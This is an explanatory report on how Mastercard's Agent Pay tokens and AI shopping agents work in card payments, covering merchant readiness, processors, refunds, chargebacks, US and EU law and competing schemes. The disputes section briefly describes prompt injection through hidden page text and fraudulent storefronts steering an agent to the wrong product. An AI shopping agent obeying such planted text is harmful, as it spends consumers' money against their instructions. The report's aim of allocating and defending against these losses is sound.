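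A three-digit code is much weaker than a cryptogram. A thief who had the token number while a code was active would have a 10% chance of guessing the code in 100 different tries. The code's expiry time helps, but Mastercard also needs to block repeated wrong guesses. The token's limits on merchant and amount matter more with a three-digit code than with a full cryptogram.

### How the issuer learns that an agent is paying

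The processor's message looks like one for a typed card number, so the issuer has to learn about the agent from Mastercard. Since 17 April 2026, Mastercard has used new values in existing message fields to tell the issuer, according to *Card Network Mandates* from SoFi Tech Solutions, which processes payments for card issuers. In the data SoFi Tech Solutions passes to issuers, a `program_id` of 08 marks an Agent Pay transaction. The new values can also identify the agent or wallet that handled the token.

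In SoFi Tech Solutions' *Relay Resistance Protocol Data*, the value 61 in the `on_behalf_service` field shows the issuer that Mastercard checked the token's data, which can include the security code (DTVC), before passing the payment on. If the check failed, a result code gives the reason, such as a replay or a format error. Other processors may use different field names.

For the shoe purchase, the issuer would therefore see the consumer's account, $139.50, the store, the Agent Pay label and the result of the code check. From the label, the issuer could know that an agent was buying, even if the store didn't, and could apply controls and alerts meant only for agents.

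The issuer still has to build such features, and even reading new values takes some work. SoFi, for example, had to add support for two new Mastercard authentication codes, unrelated to Agent Pay, to stop payments with those codes from being wrongly declined. According to Mastercard, Sinead O'Connor, who runs the consumer bank at Banamex, said a live test of an agent's payment in Latin America showed the importance of continuing to develop "issuer controls and operational readiness".

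### Three levels of preparation for stores

Mastercard's guide for stores divides the preparation into three levels:

| | Level 1: the ordinary web page | Level 2: a page adapted for agents | Level 3: a programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Reads the store's pages and fills in its form | Uses a simpler checkout that the store serves to agents | Sends the order and payment directly to the store's systems |
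| Work for the store | Admit legitimate agents, label the form fields and remove obstacles | Maintain a second checkout, add structured product data and check signed payment data | Build or buy interfaces for products, baskets, payments and orders, and keep prices and stock current |
| Main benefit | A quick start at low cost | Fewer failed checkouts and better recognition of customers | No errors from misreading a web page |
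| Suitable merchant | A store with a simple checkout and few agent visits | A store that already sees many agents and wants more of them to finish | A large retailer, or a store whose e-commerce supplier provides the connection |

Much of Level 1 is ordinary good web design. Agents read a page through screenshots, its code, or the accessibility tree, which is the list of buttons and boxes that a browser prepares for screen readers. Standard labels such as `cc-number`, `cc-exp` and `cc-csc` help the agent identify the boxes for the card number, expiry date and security code. A size menu built from unusual components could stop the shoe purchase before the agent reaches payment. Mastercard warns of lower success rates at this level.

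At Level 2, the store removes pop-ups, chat windows, advertisements and offers of extra products from the agent's checkout. Offers of extra products earn money from human shoppers, but the store loses little by hiding them from an agent that is allowed to buy only one pair of shoes.

The store can also check that nobody has altered the payment details on the way. The agent signs a hash of the token number, the expiry month, the last two digits of the expiry year and the security code. The store hashes the same details from its checkout form, and Mastercard advises declining the payment if the two hashes differ.

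This check could easily reject honest payments. Mastercard's sample payment data gives the year as four digits (2031), but the hash uses two, so a store that hashed all four would find a mismatch on every order. Many stores also use card fields that their processor hosts, so the store never sees the token and only the processor could run the check. Mastercard's guide puts the hash in the request's headers in one part and in the body in another, so its location is unclear. A store should probably record mismatches for a few weeks before declining payments over them.

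Level 2 also includes WebMCP, a browser feature from Google and Microsoft. It lets a page list actions such as "search products" or "check out", which the agent can call without working out where to click. WebMCP appeared as an early preview in Chrome in February 2026, and Mastercard's guide still describes it that way, so stores that use it need to keep their ordinary forms working.

### Buying through a commerce protocol

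At Level 3 there is no form to fill in, so the agent can send a full cryptogram instead of a DTVC. Before taking payment, the store must also compare the order with the consumer's recorded intent, a check that is optional at the lower levels.

Commerce protocols give agents and stores a common format for products, baskets and orders. Without one, each agent platform would have to add support for every store's own interface. The two main protocols are Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI developed with Stripe.

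The first large trial of ACP was Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched in September 2025 to let US users buy products inside a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI closed the service in March 2026. According to Mastercard, only about a dozen merchants had managed to connect. Stores struggled to keep price and stock information current, and most users preferred to pay at a checkout they knew. The connection also worked only with ChatGPT, so merchants got little return on the cost of building it.

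ACP now mainly supplies product data to ChatGPT, and shoppers pay in the retailer's app or on its website. Merchants pay for traffic instead of paying the original 4% fee on each sale. On the running shoes, that fee would have been $5.58, on top of the $3.49 that the issuer, the network and the acquirer take from the card payment.

A store that supports the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) won't necessarily receive agentic tokens. Checkout.com's developer reference for ACP includes a sample payment whose number type is `fpan`, meaning the real card number. Merchants that want the limits and labels of Agent Pay should ask which credential the platform will send.

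Google released UCP in January 2026 with more than 20 partners, and eligible US merchants can sell through it in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In the "native" version, Google's software displays the checkout, while the "embedded" version shows the merchant's own checkout inside the AI service. Native checkout would suit a standard pair of running shoes, but a store that fits custom insoles might need the embedded version so that it can ask customers its own questions.

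The card networks are also selling services that let stores avoid connecting to each protocol separately. Visa launched Intelligent Commerce Connect as a pilot in April 2026 and aimed to make it generally available in June. It covers ACP, UCP and several other protocols, and accepts cards from other networks. Pulse 2.0's *Mastercard Launches Agent Connect And Expands Agent Suite For Merchants* describes a similar Mastercard service that is starting in the United States. These services save development work but give the networks more influence over how stores reach agents.

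Building a Level 3 connection looks like a poor investment for an independent shoe store at this point. The store can label its forms properly, watch how agents behave and wait for its e-commerce supplier to support a protocol. Mastercard likewise advises most merchants to focus on Levels 1 and 2.

### Whether existing checkouts work unchanged

Merchants and processors still need to prepare for agents' tokenized purchases, according to *Payment Networks Earnings*, PYMNTS's roundup from early November 2026. Mastercard, however, has repeatedly told merchants that they have little to do. Chief executive Michael Miebach said in October 2025 that they could "benefit on day one", according to Digital Commerce 360's *Mastercard agentic commerce is here* (2025). In its guide for stores, Mastercard promises that "your checkout forms work as-is" and that payment logic needs no changes.

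Mastercard's promise is about the format of the payment. A form that accepts a card number can usually accept a token, and the processor can send it on in the same message. But a successful purchase by an agent also depends on what happens before the agent reaches the form and after the first payment, so merchants still have work to do.

Even the narrow promise has exceptions. If a merchant tells Mastercard that it wants only real card numbers, Mastercard refuses to give the platform a token for that store. The merchant would see only an abandoned checkout. Some checkout forms also compare a card's first digits with a list of known card ranges, and an old list may not include the ranges for tokens.

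#### Bot rules and fraud models

Signature checks can get a registered agent past the store's bot rules, but its fraud model may still reject the order. The agent fills in the form within seconds from a rented cloud server, much like a thief testing stolen cards. Its token also differs from the card number the customer normally uses, so a regular customer can look like a first-time buyer.

A payment account reference, an identifier that a card shares with all of its tokens, can help with the second problem. Mastercard includes one in its sample payment data. If the processor passes it on, the store can connect the agent's purchase with the customer's earlier ones without seeing the card number.

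Mastercard recommends keeping normal fraud screening for agents' orders. That makes sense, since a registered agent can still be working for a thief who got past the cardholder checks. The store should also record which agent, if any, placed each order, so that it can train its fraud model to recognize agents' ordinary purchases.

#### Extra identity checks

Many stores use 3-D Secure, which lets the issuer verify the cardholder during an online purchase. The issuer sometimes asks the shopper for a code or a confirmation, which an agent usually can't provide.

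Mastercard advises stores to skip this challenge for registered agents, because the platform should already have verified the consumer. It advises keeping 3-D Secure for unregistered agents, although their purchases will then stall unless the consumer steps in. A newer version of 3-D Secure lets the cardholder approve the payment in a banking app while the agent waits, but the issuer must support it.

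Combining the two systems can also cause a decline. Cybersource's *Required Fields for Authorizing a Payment Using Merchant Decryption for Mastercard* warns that Barclays declines any payment that uses both 3-D Secure 2.0 and a network token through one Worldpay service. The warning isn't specific to agents, but a store with that setup should find out whether the restriction applies to agentic tokens.

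Turning off 3-D Secure may also cost the store money, because a successful check often makes the issuer responsible for fraud losses. The store should ask its acquirer whether an agentic token gives the same protection.

#### Changed totals

Suppose the store shows a total of $139.50, then adds a $4 delivery surcharge after the agent has its token. The new total of $143.50 is still below the consumer's $150 limit, but the network may refuse the payment if the token is limited to $139.50. In Basis Theory's system, the consumer would then have to confirm a new mandate, because only $10.50 of the old mandate is left.

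The store can avoid this by calculating tax and delivery before it asks for payment details. A total below the recorded amount should cause less trouble. Mastercard's Level 3 checks, for example, reject an order only if it costs more than that amount.

Full cryptograms raise the same issue. Valitor's *Token transactions* describes a Mastercard cryptogram that ties a payment to a specific amount and merchant, and notes that the final amount may differ. Stores whose totals often change after checkout, such as grocers that sell food by weight, should ask their processor how much variation Mastercard allows.

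#### Split shipments

Suppose the consumer had also allowed the agent to buy a $60 jacket, which the store ships from another warehouse. The store's simplest approach is to get one authorization for $199.50, then submit $139.50 and $60 for collection separately as each parcel ships.

Some stores instead request a new authorization for each parcel. The first request uses up the DTVC, so the second has no valid code, and a single-use token would fail anyway. If the token allows another payment, the store's processor has to mark that payment as merchant-initiated. Mastercard's *AN 5524 Cardholder Initiated Transaction and Merchant Initiated Transaction Indicators* (2022) introduced a standard indicator for this, which acquirers and issuers must support. A processor that already handles split shipments for saved cards probably needs few changes, but the agent's token may not allow more than one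 payment.

#### Repeat charges

Subscriptions have a similar problem. If the agent signs the consumer up for a new pair of shoes every six months, the first payment may succeed and the second fail because the token has expired. Mastercard expects the platform to verify the cardholder when the consumer sets up repeat payments, so the consumer shouldn't have to approve each one. The store still needs a token that permits later charges, and it should confirm that it will get one before offering subscriptions through agents.

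The store could also attempt a repeat charge by accident, because many checkouts save the card after a purchase. If the store saves the agent's token as the customer's card, the customer may click "pay with saved card" next month and get a decline. Stores should turn off automatic saving for agents' payments.

### What the processors have ready

All six processors in the table can probably already carry a token with a DTVC, because it looks like an ordinary card. Their public announcements cover additional features, such as support for a commerce protocol or a way to verify the consumer's instructions.

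| Processor | What it has done | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiserv | Integrated Agent Pay into its merchant platform, and plans to use Mastercard's Agent Suite for Merchants, which builds on a suite introduced in January 2026 | Integration announced, with no public figures for live use |
| Adyen | Collaborated on Web Bot Auth by October 2025, and joined UCP in January 2026 and Verifiable Intent after its March release | Announced |
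| Worldpay | Collaborated on Web Bot Auth by October 2025, and joined Verifiable Intent after its March 2026 release | Announced |
| Checkout.com | Became an Agent Pay launch partner in April 2025, and has published an ACP interface with a sample dated September 2025 | Test interface available for ACP, Agent Pay work announced |
| Stripe | Developed ACP with OpenAI, and offers its own Shared Payment Tokens | Shared Payment Tokens in service, Instant Checkout closed in March 2026 |
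| PayPal | Its Braintree business became an Agent Pay launch partner in April 2025, and PayPal also supports ACP | Announced |

Fiserv makes the clearest promise to merchants. It told PYMNTS that agents' payments would follow the same authorization, settlement and reconciliation steps as other payments, including on its Clover system for smaller businesses. Merchants wouldn't need to write special software to manage the agents. The promise covers only the payment, not problems with a store's size menu or delivery charges.

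Partnerships are weak evidence that a product is ready. Mastercard named Braintree and Checkout.com at Agent Pay's launch, but a merchant can't infer from that whether it can find agents' payments in its reports today. Even a published interface may not be open to every merchant. For example, Checkout.com's ACP interface returns an error if Checkout.com hasn't enabled the merchant for the agent platform being used.

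Live payments are better evidence. According to Mastercard, an agent in Australia bought cinema tickets from Event Cinemas with a Commonwealth Bank debit card, and the issuer, acquirer and merchant could all see that an agent had made the purchase. A merchant should ask its processor whether it can also show which purchases were made by agents, and whether it supports split shipments and repeat charges on agentic tokens.

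### A test plan for merchants

The best test is to have a registered agent make a real purchase of a cheap item. The merchant should also buy the same item by hand with an ordinary card. If both purchases fail, the agent probably isn't the cause.

Mastercard's own test list includes adding and removing items, completing a purchase, and recovering from a declined payment or an item that is out of stock. The plan below adds the problems specific to tokens:

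| What to try | How it can fail | What the merchant would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent browse to the checkout | Bot rules block it | The CDN's log shows a CAPTCHA or a refusal, and the visit ends there |
| Let it choose a size and fill in the form | It can't identify a menu or a box | Repeated form errors, or agents leaving from the same page |
| Have the platform request a token for the store | Mastercard's records say the store accepts only real card numbers | Agents reach the payment page but never submit a payment, and the platform reports a restricted merchant |
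| Submit the token | The form doesn't recognize its first digits | An "invalid card number" message, with no request at the processor |
| Place a normal order | The store's fraud model rejects it | A refusal in the fraud tool, with no request at the processor |
| Leave 3-D Secure on | The agent can't answer the challenge | The payment times out or comes back unauthenticated |
| Wait until the DTVC expires | The network rejects the code | A decline for a wrong security code, although the token number is right |
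| Submit the same order twice | The store creates two orders | Two identical orders minutes apart, one of them probably unpaid |
| Add a delivery charge late | The total exceeds the token's limit | Declines only on orders whose total rose after the agent got its token |
| Ship one order in two parcels | The second payment has no valid code | The first parcel's payment succeeds and the second fails |
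| Renew a subscription or reuse a saved token | The token has expired or was for one use | The first payment succeeds and every later one fails |
| Compare the payment hashes | The store formats the date differently | A mismatch on every agent order, including correct ones |
| Sell the last pair while the agent is paying | The store's stock data is out of date | An authorized payment for shoes the store can't ship |

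The merchant should repeat these tests after any change to its checkout, because a new pop-up or menu can stop agents without affecting human shoppers. It should also track the share of agent checkouts that succeed, though small changes mean little while there are few of them. With 40 attempts a month, a drop from 36 successes to 34 could easily be chance.

If the issuer doesn't receive or read the Agent Pay label, the payment can still succeed, and nothing in the merchant's records will show that the issuer treated it as an ordinary purchase. To test for this, the merchant needs an issuer willing to look up the payment and say what it received.

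## Handling refunds, disputes and losses

If the shoes arrive in the wrong size, or a thief orders them on somebody else's card, the cardholder can get the $139.50 back through a refund or a chargeback. In a refund, the store agrees to return the money. In a chargeback, the issuer takes the money back, and the store can contest it.

### How a refund reaches the card

The store doesn't need the real card number to give a refund. Its processor has a reference for the original payment, and an ordinary card refund follows that payment's path in reverse:

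1. The store tells its processor to refund $139.50 against the original payment.
2. The processor sends the network a credit with the token number.
3. The network looks up the card behind the token and passes the credit to the issuer.
4. The issuer credits the consumer's account and takes back the $2.79 in rewards.

The token's spending limits shouldn't block a refund, because the money is going to the cardholder. An expired token shouldn't block one either, provided the network can still match it to the card. A merchant should test both cases, since many returns happen weeks after the sale.

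Returns in person are more awkward because the last digits of the card used to pay will differ from those on the receipt. The store should find the payment by order number. Refunding a different card would give thieves an easy way to turn stolen cards into cash.

The refund goes to the account that paid. If the platform used its own prepaid card, the money goes back to that card and the consumer has to get it from the platform. A refund also probably doesn't restore the spending limit in Basis Theory's system, so a consumer who wants a replacement in the right size would have to approve a second purchase.

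### How a chargeback proceeds

Only the issuer can start a chargeback, according to Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023). The issuer must choose a reason from one of four categories: fraud, missing authorization, processing errors such as a duplicate charge, and cardholder disputes, which include defective or undelivered goods.

The merchant gets a chance to settle first. ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* (2026) describes a step in which Mastercard alerts the merchant, which can give a refund or send evidence that the cardholder made the purchase. If the merchant doesn't respond, the formal process begins:

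| Stage | What happens | Who is out $139.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The consumer contacts the issuer, which may credit the account while it investigates | The issuer, if it gives the credit |
| First chargeback | The issuer gives its reason, and Mastercard takes the money from the acquirer | The acquirer, which normally collects it from the store |
| Second presentment | The acquirer rejects the chargeback and sends the store's evidence | The issuer |
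| Pre-arbitration | The issuer explains why it still objects | The issuer, unless the acquirer accepts or stays silent for 30 days |
| Arbitration | The acquirer has 10 days to respond, then Mastercard rules | The losing side, possibly with fees on top |

The side that loses a dispute has 45 days to appeal. Merchants have much less time to answer a dispute than cardholders have to file one. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software, says cardholders typically have 120 days to dispute a Visa payment. Adyen, an acquirer, gives merchants 9 days to respond if the payment was processed locally in the United States or Canada.

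Fighting a dispute is also expensive. Each chargeback costs a merchant an average of $128 in outside fees and internal work, according to Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025). At that cost, a store that won a dispute over the shoes would keep about $8 of the $136.01 it received, before paying for the shoes. An early refund can therefore make sense even when the store is right. The store should check for an open chargeback first, because a refund on top of a chargeback pays the consumer twice.

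The agent platform has no role in this process. The network divides losses between issuers and acquirers, and acquirers pass their share on to merchants by contract. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises to preserve the card's protections for "eligible disputes". But Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) reports that, under the wallet's terms, OpenAI does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it.

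### Four ways the shoe purchase can go wrong

The table assumes that a registered agent paid with an agentic token.

| What went wrong | Likely category | Store's evidence | Cardholder's or consumer's evidence | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief enrolled the card | Fraud | Valid token, agent signature and mandate | Signs that somebody else passed the enrollment check | The issuer |
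| The agent bought the wrong size | Cardholder dispute, though a poor fit | The order and proof of delivery | The request, if it named the right size | The consumer, unless the store accepts a return or doesn't contest the dispute |
| A deceptive page led the agent to a different product | Cardholder dispute over misdescribed or counterfeit goods | The product listing | A copy of the page the agent read | The deceptive seller, or its acquirer |
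| The consumer regrets a correct purchase | None | A matching mandate and proof of delivery | None | The consumer, unless the store accepts a return |

#### A thief enrolled the card

The mandate doesn't help in this case, because the thief signed it on their own phone. The relevant records are the issuer's, such as where it sent the one-time code and whether somebody had just changed the phone number on the account.

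Chargeflow expects the issuer to bear the fraud loss when a verified agent pays with an authenticated token. Reshmi Suresh, who runs agentic commerce at Worldpay, agrees in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, saying that such cases generally follow the existing rules for authenticated token payments. But Chargeflow says an agent's signature or label isn't enough to shift the loss to the issuer. The store needs proof that the payment met the network's conditions. If the agent types in an ordinary card number instead, the store normally bears the loss.

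#### The agent bought the wrong size

If a consumer asks for a size 9 but the agent orders a size 8, the store ships what the agent ordered, so a "not as described" dispute doesn't really fit. According to TinyFish's *Who Pays to Unwind It*, neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public guides have a dispute code for an agent that misread its instructions.

A mandate that names size 9 can count against a store that shipped a size 8. If the agent used an ordinary checkout form, the store may never have seen the mandate. With a Level 3 connection, the store has to compare the order with the consumer's recorded intent, so the issuer could reasonably ask why it shipped the wrong size. Chargeflow goes further and expects the store to lose the dispute unless the order matched both the listing and the mandate, which would be harsh on a store that never received the mandate.

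An exchange is the sensible outcome, with the consumer probably paying the postage. If the store doesn't take returns, the consumer has a better claim against the agent platform, under whatever terms it offers.

#### A deceptive page changed the agent's choice

If a seller misdescribes a $149 pair as a different model, the consumer has the same claim as any other shopper. ACI Worldwide warns of fraudulent storefronts built to exploit how agents select merchants. If such a seller disappears with the money, its acquirer bears the loss.

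Prompt injection through hidden text is harder to deal with, because the goods can match the visible listing and the purchase can fit the mandate. The consumer would need a copy of the page as the agent received it, but the seller can change the page minutes after the sale. Agent platforms should therefore save a copy with each order.

The page might also belong to somebody other than the store, such as the operator of a fake review site. An honest store that sold what it advertised should win that dispute.

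#### The consumer regrets a correct purchase

No chargeback category covers regret, so a consumer who regrets a purchase depends on the store's return policy. A consumer who misses the return deadline might claim not to have authorized the purchase, and a signed mandate is most useful in that case.

It also replaces evidence that agents tend to remove. One of Visa's existing ways to rebut a false fraud claim is to match details, such as the network address and device, with the customer's earlier purchases. Chargeflow points out that an agent's traffic often comes from the platform's servers, so those details may have nothing to do with the customer.

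### US law on credit and debit cards

Two federal regulations cover these disputes. Regulation Z applies to credit cards, and Regulation E applies to debit cards and other electronic transfers from a bank account.

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized when the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A thief's purchase meets that test, but an agent's purchase of shoes in the wrong size probably doesn't, because the consumer gave the agent authority to buy shoes.

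Giving a card to an agent closely resembles giving one to a relative or coworker. Under the regulation's official commentary, a cardholder who does the latter is liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. The commentary also treats a transaction initiated through fraud as unauthorized. A consumer could argue that this covers an attacker who hijacks an agent with hidden text, though the commentary wasn't written with that in mind.

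Cardholders can also dispute billing errors, including goods that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. They have to write to the issuer within 60 days after it sends the first statement with the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute, and the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. This process works well if the store sent the wrong size, but less well if the agent ordered the wrong size.

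Debit cards are riskier because the money has already left the account. Under Regulation E, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50. Waiting longer can raise that to $500, and a consumer who ignores a statement for more than 60 days can face unlimited liability for later transfers.

Regulation E is also more explicit about delegation. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the card, or another means of access to the account, to the person who made the transfer. This exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) concludes that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reaches the same conclusion about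 an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price.

Agentic tokens give consumers a decent counterargument. The agent never gets the card number, and Mastercard issues a credential tied to what the consumer confirmed, so a consumer could argue that they never furnished access for anything outside those limits. That would help if the agent somehow spent $500, but not if it bought the wrong shoes for $139.50. According to Chargeflow, regulators haven't yet applied either regulation's definitions to AI agents.

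Card networks go beyond the law by promising cardholders no liability for unauthorized payments. That promise may not help when an agent buys the wrong size, because the payment may not count as unauthorized. A consumer who stops trusting an agent should therefore tell the bank as well as remove the card from the platform.

### European payment law

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, requires strong customer authentication for most online card payments. The consumer must prove their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee.

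A consumer can meet these requirements by approving the final basket with a passkey. But a consumer who lets an agent buy from any of three stores while they sleep has trouble meeting them, because the store and price aren't known when they give permission. Suresh warns that the rules as written can stop an agent's payment from completing.

Merchants can charge a saved card later without the customer present, as they do for subscriptions, if the customer authenticated the original agreement. But FBT Gibbons notes that when the agent chooses the merchant, there may be no earlier agreement to rely on.

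PSD2 protects consumers well against theft. The payment provider generally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, and the consumer usually bears at most €50 of the loss. If the provider didn't require strong authentication, the consumer bears none of it unless they acted fraudulently. As in the United States, it is less clear whether a purchase counts as unauthorized when the consumer approved the agent but not that purchase.

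A new Payment Services Regulation and a third directive, PSD3, are due to replace these rules. EU negotiators reached political agreement on both in November 2025, but neither applied as of mid-November 2026, according to Chargeflow. Chargeflow expects them to have little effect on disputes over agents' card purchases, because summaries of the agreed texts focus on bank-transfer scams and outsourcing.

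When EU consumers regret an online purchase, withdrawing from it is more useful than seeking a chargeback. They can usually do so within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, although they may have to pay for the return.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed rules specifically for shopping agents as part of its Digital Fairness Act. When they first use an agent, consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet limits such as a maximum price, or none. An agent provider with a financial interest in a deal would have to disclose that interest and get the consumer's confirmation. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the proposal has no rule on who pays for a chargeback.

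Chargeflow reports that the UK Treasury closed a consultation on agentic payments on 6 October 2026 and had not published a response by 16 November.

### What Visa and Mastercard published in 2026

Visa had added rules for agent purchases to its public rulebook by April 2026. According to Chargeflow, the 24 October edition allows an agent to buy only within the criteria the cardholder set and requires an order confirmation to remain available for at least 120 days. Rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for anything the agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment.

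An agent that buys outside the cardholder's criteria breaks Visa's rules, yet the cardholder is still responsible for the purchase. Visa can disqualify the provider from its program, but that doesn't return anyone's money. The section contains no dispute procedure or guidance on how an issuer should weigh the cardholder's responsibility against a complaint.

The rule also can't take away the protection that Regulation Z gives the thief's victim. Visa's rulebook binds the companies in its network, while a cardholder's obligations come from the card agreement and the law.

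Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them. In its guide for stores, Mastercard says that the standard chargeback rights and dispute procedures apply. These help a buyer who receives defective goods, but they also have to cover disputes over instructions that an agent misunderstood, even though Mastercard wrote them for people who do their own shopping.

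EMVCo's draft framework for agentic payments, published in September, doesn't fill the gap either, because it doesn't address disputes or liability.

### American Express's Agent Purchase Protection

American Express has made the most specific promise about agents' mistakes. It announced Agent Purchase Protection on 14 April 2026, and American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the main terms:

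- The consumer must use a US credit card that American Express issued.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
- American Express must receive a purchase intent from the agent that the cardholder has authenticated.
- The purchase must deviate from that intent.
- The cardholder must first start a return with the merchant, where possible.

The cover includes the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. It excludes fraudulent claims and may exclude intent that is subjective or impossible to verify, such as "best" or "really nice". So a consumer who authenticated "size 9" should have a claim when a size 8 arrives, but one who asked for "comfortable running shoes" probably wouldn't. If hidden text misled the agent, the consumer might also have no claim if the shoes still matched a loosely worded intent.

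The company says it will offer the protection "in the future" and provide full terms later. It can change those terms at any time.

The protection also adds little for users of ChatGPT Wallet, the first agent to use the developer kit. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that users check the final cart and confirm each purchase. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that this approval creates a record of the purchase. If the cart showed a size 8 and the consumer approved it, the purchase matches the authenticated intent. The protection would matter much more for an agent that buys without asking the consumer to approve each purchase.

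It is unclear whether American Express's protection against agent mistakes helps merchants. Luke Gebb, who heads innovation at the company, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that it would back both the consumer and the merchant when an agent makes a mistake. But the published terms cover only cardholders, and Suresh writes that they don't resolve what losses the merchant absorbs. When Fortune (2026) asked about the cost, Gebb said that agents will improve and that confident customers will bring more spending to the network.

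Mastercard, which doesn't issue cards itself, would have to persuade its banks to fund similar cover or pay for it.

### Merchants' worry, and the case for signed mandates

Merchants fear that they will pay for mistakes made by software they neither chose nor control. Suresh writes that without a signed mandate, a disagreement between shopper and agent becomes "a coin flip", and that issuers tend to side with the cardholder. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports the company's warning that existing procedures assume a human decided to buy. Worldpay, Chargebacks911 and Chargeflow sell services for managing this risk, so they have reason to stress it, but the published rules support their basic point.

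The cost can go beyond individual orders, because networks monitor merchants with too many chargebacks. If agents place a share *a* of orders, the overall dispute rate is

overall rate = *a* × agents' rate + (1 − *a*) × other customers' rate

Chargeflow knows of no public figure for how often consumers dispute agents' orders. In a hypothetical case where consumers dispute 6% of agents' orders and 0.6% of all others, a merchant's overall dispute rate reaches 1.5% once agents place a sixth of its orders. A 1.5% rate is one of the triggers for Visa's and Mastercard's monitoring programs. Visa's standard threshold also requires 1,500 fraud and dispute records in a month, and Mastercard's starts at 100 chargebacks, so an independent shoe store is unlikely to reach either.

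Mastercard replies that signed mandates will settle these cases. Fourez promises "a clear audit trail" that lets everyone resolve a dispute quickly and fairly. Fiserv's Sanjay Saraf expects Verifiable Intent to improve merchants' results in disputes.

This argument is convincing when a consumer regrets buying the shoes and denies having approved them. A valid mandate for that pair, signed on the consumer's own phone, is better evidence than a network address. The argument is much less convincing when the request is ambiguous. If the mandate specifies only "running shoes, at most $150", it shows that the consumer allowed the purchase, but not whether the agent misunderstood the size.

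The evidence also has to last until the dispute. A Verifiable Intent mandate expires within 30 days, while a cardholder may complain months later. The signatures on an expired mandate still prove what the parties signed, but somebody has to keep the documents and the public keys needed to check the signatures. Visa's 120-day minimum for order confirmations matches its typical dispute window, but some Visa disputes can arrive up to 540 days later.

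Above all, mandates need a rule for how they affect disputes. Mastercard could decide, for example, to reject a consumer's claim that they didn't authorize a purchase if it matches a mandate from their own device. It could also make the agent platform bear the loss when the agent ignored a clear instruction that the store never saw. Platforms would have to agree to that second rule, since they aren't subject to chargebacks today. Large merchants can ask for an indemnity in a direct contract with a platform, but a shoe store has no such contract when an agent shops through the store's ordinary website.

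## Choosing between tokenized cards and other ways to pay

A consumer who pays by credit card gets rewards and dispute rights, which the store helps fund through the card fees it pays. An agent can compare payment methods as easily as it compares prices. Mastercard's tokens therefore have to compete with Visa's, with digital wallets, and with bank and stablecoin payments that can avoid the card networks.

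### Visa Intelligent Commerce

Visa's product for agent payments closely resembles Mastercard's. In an article about its work with OpenAI, Visa (2026) describes network tokens "bound to specific agents and use cases", with limits on spending and merchant category. The *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* (2025) from Cybersource, a payment processor that Visa owns, shows how a purchase worked in the September 2025 pilot.

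1. The consumer adds a card and verifies their identity to activate a token for it.
2. The consumer says what they want and verifies their identity again. One of the guide's examples happens to be black running shoes in size 10.5 for at most $150.
3. The platform registers the request with Cybersource and gets back an instruction ID.
4. The agent shows matching products. The consumer chooses one, then chooses which card to use.
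5. The platform exchanges the instruction ID for payment credentials, pays, and reports the result to Cybersource.

Because of step 4, keeping the consumer's chosen card doesn't set Mastercard apart from Visa, though the limits on the agent can differ. Cybersource's mandates require an amount, a description and an expiry time, but the merchant's name is optional, whereas Basis Theory's system requires it. A shopper with three acceptable stores could therefore approve one Cybersource mandate instead of three, but it would do less to stop the agent from paying a store outside those three.

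Visa announced its partnership with OpenAI on 10 June 2026. ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the network as already embedded in ChatGPT and able to pay potentially any merchant that accepts Visa. But Visa (2026) wrote in its announcement that its payment capabilities "will be integrated" into OpenAI's products. In September, Sataua reported that Visa Intelligent Commerce was still being deployed.

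OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November with Mastercard and American Express as well as Visa, so Visa did not gain exclusivity by announcing early. The wallet is less autonomous than Visa's June example, in which ChatGPT finds and buys headphones for under $150, because wallet users confirm each purchase. Visa and OpenAI did not disclose what merchants or customers would pay for the June arrangement.

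### Digital wallets and bank payments

A purchase through Apple Pay or Google Pay is usually a card payment, with the same interchange fees and chargeback rights. A wallet such as PayPal also lets the buyer pay from a stored balance or a bank account. In that case, the wallet company sets the merchant's fee, writes the dispute rules, and controls the payment credential.

A direct bank payment can be a direct debit or an instant transfer. With a direct debit, the store collects the money from the consumer's account, which usually takes a day or more and can fail if the account is empty. With an instant transfer, the consumer's bank sends the money within seconds. US consumers can dispute an unauthorized direct debit, but instant transfers are normally final, so the consumer depends on the store for a refund.

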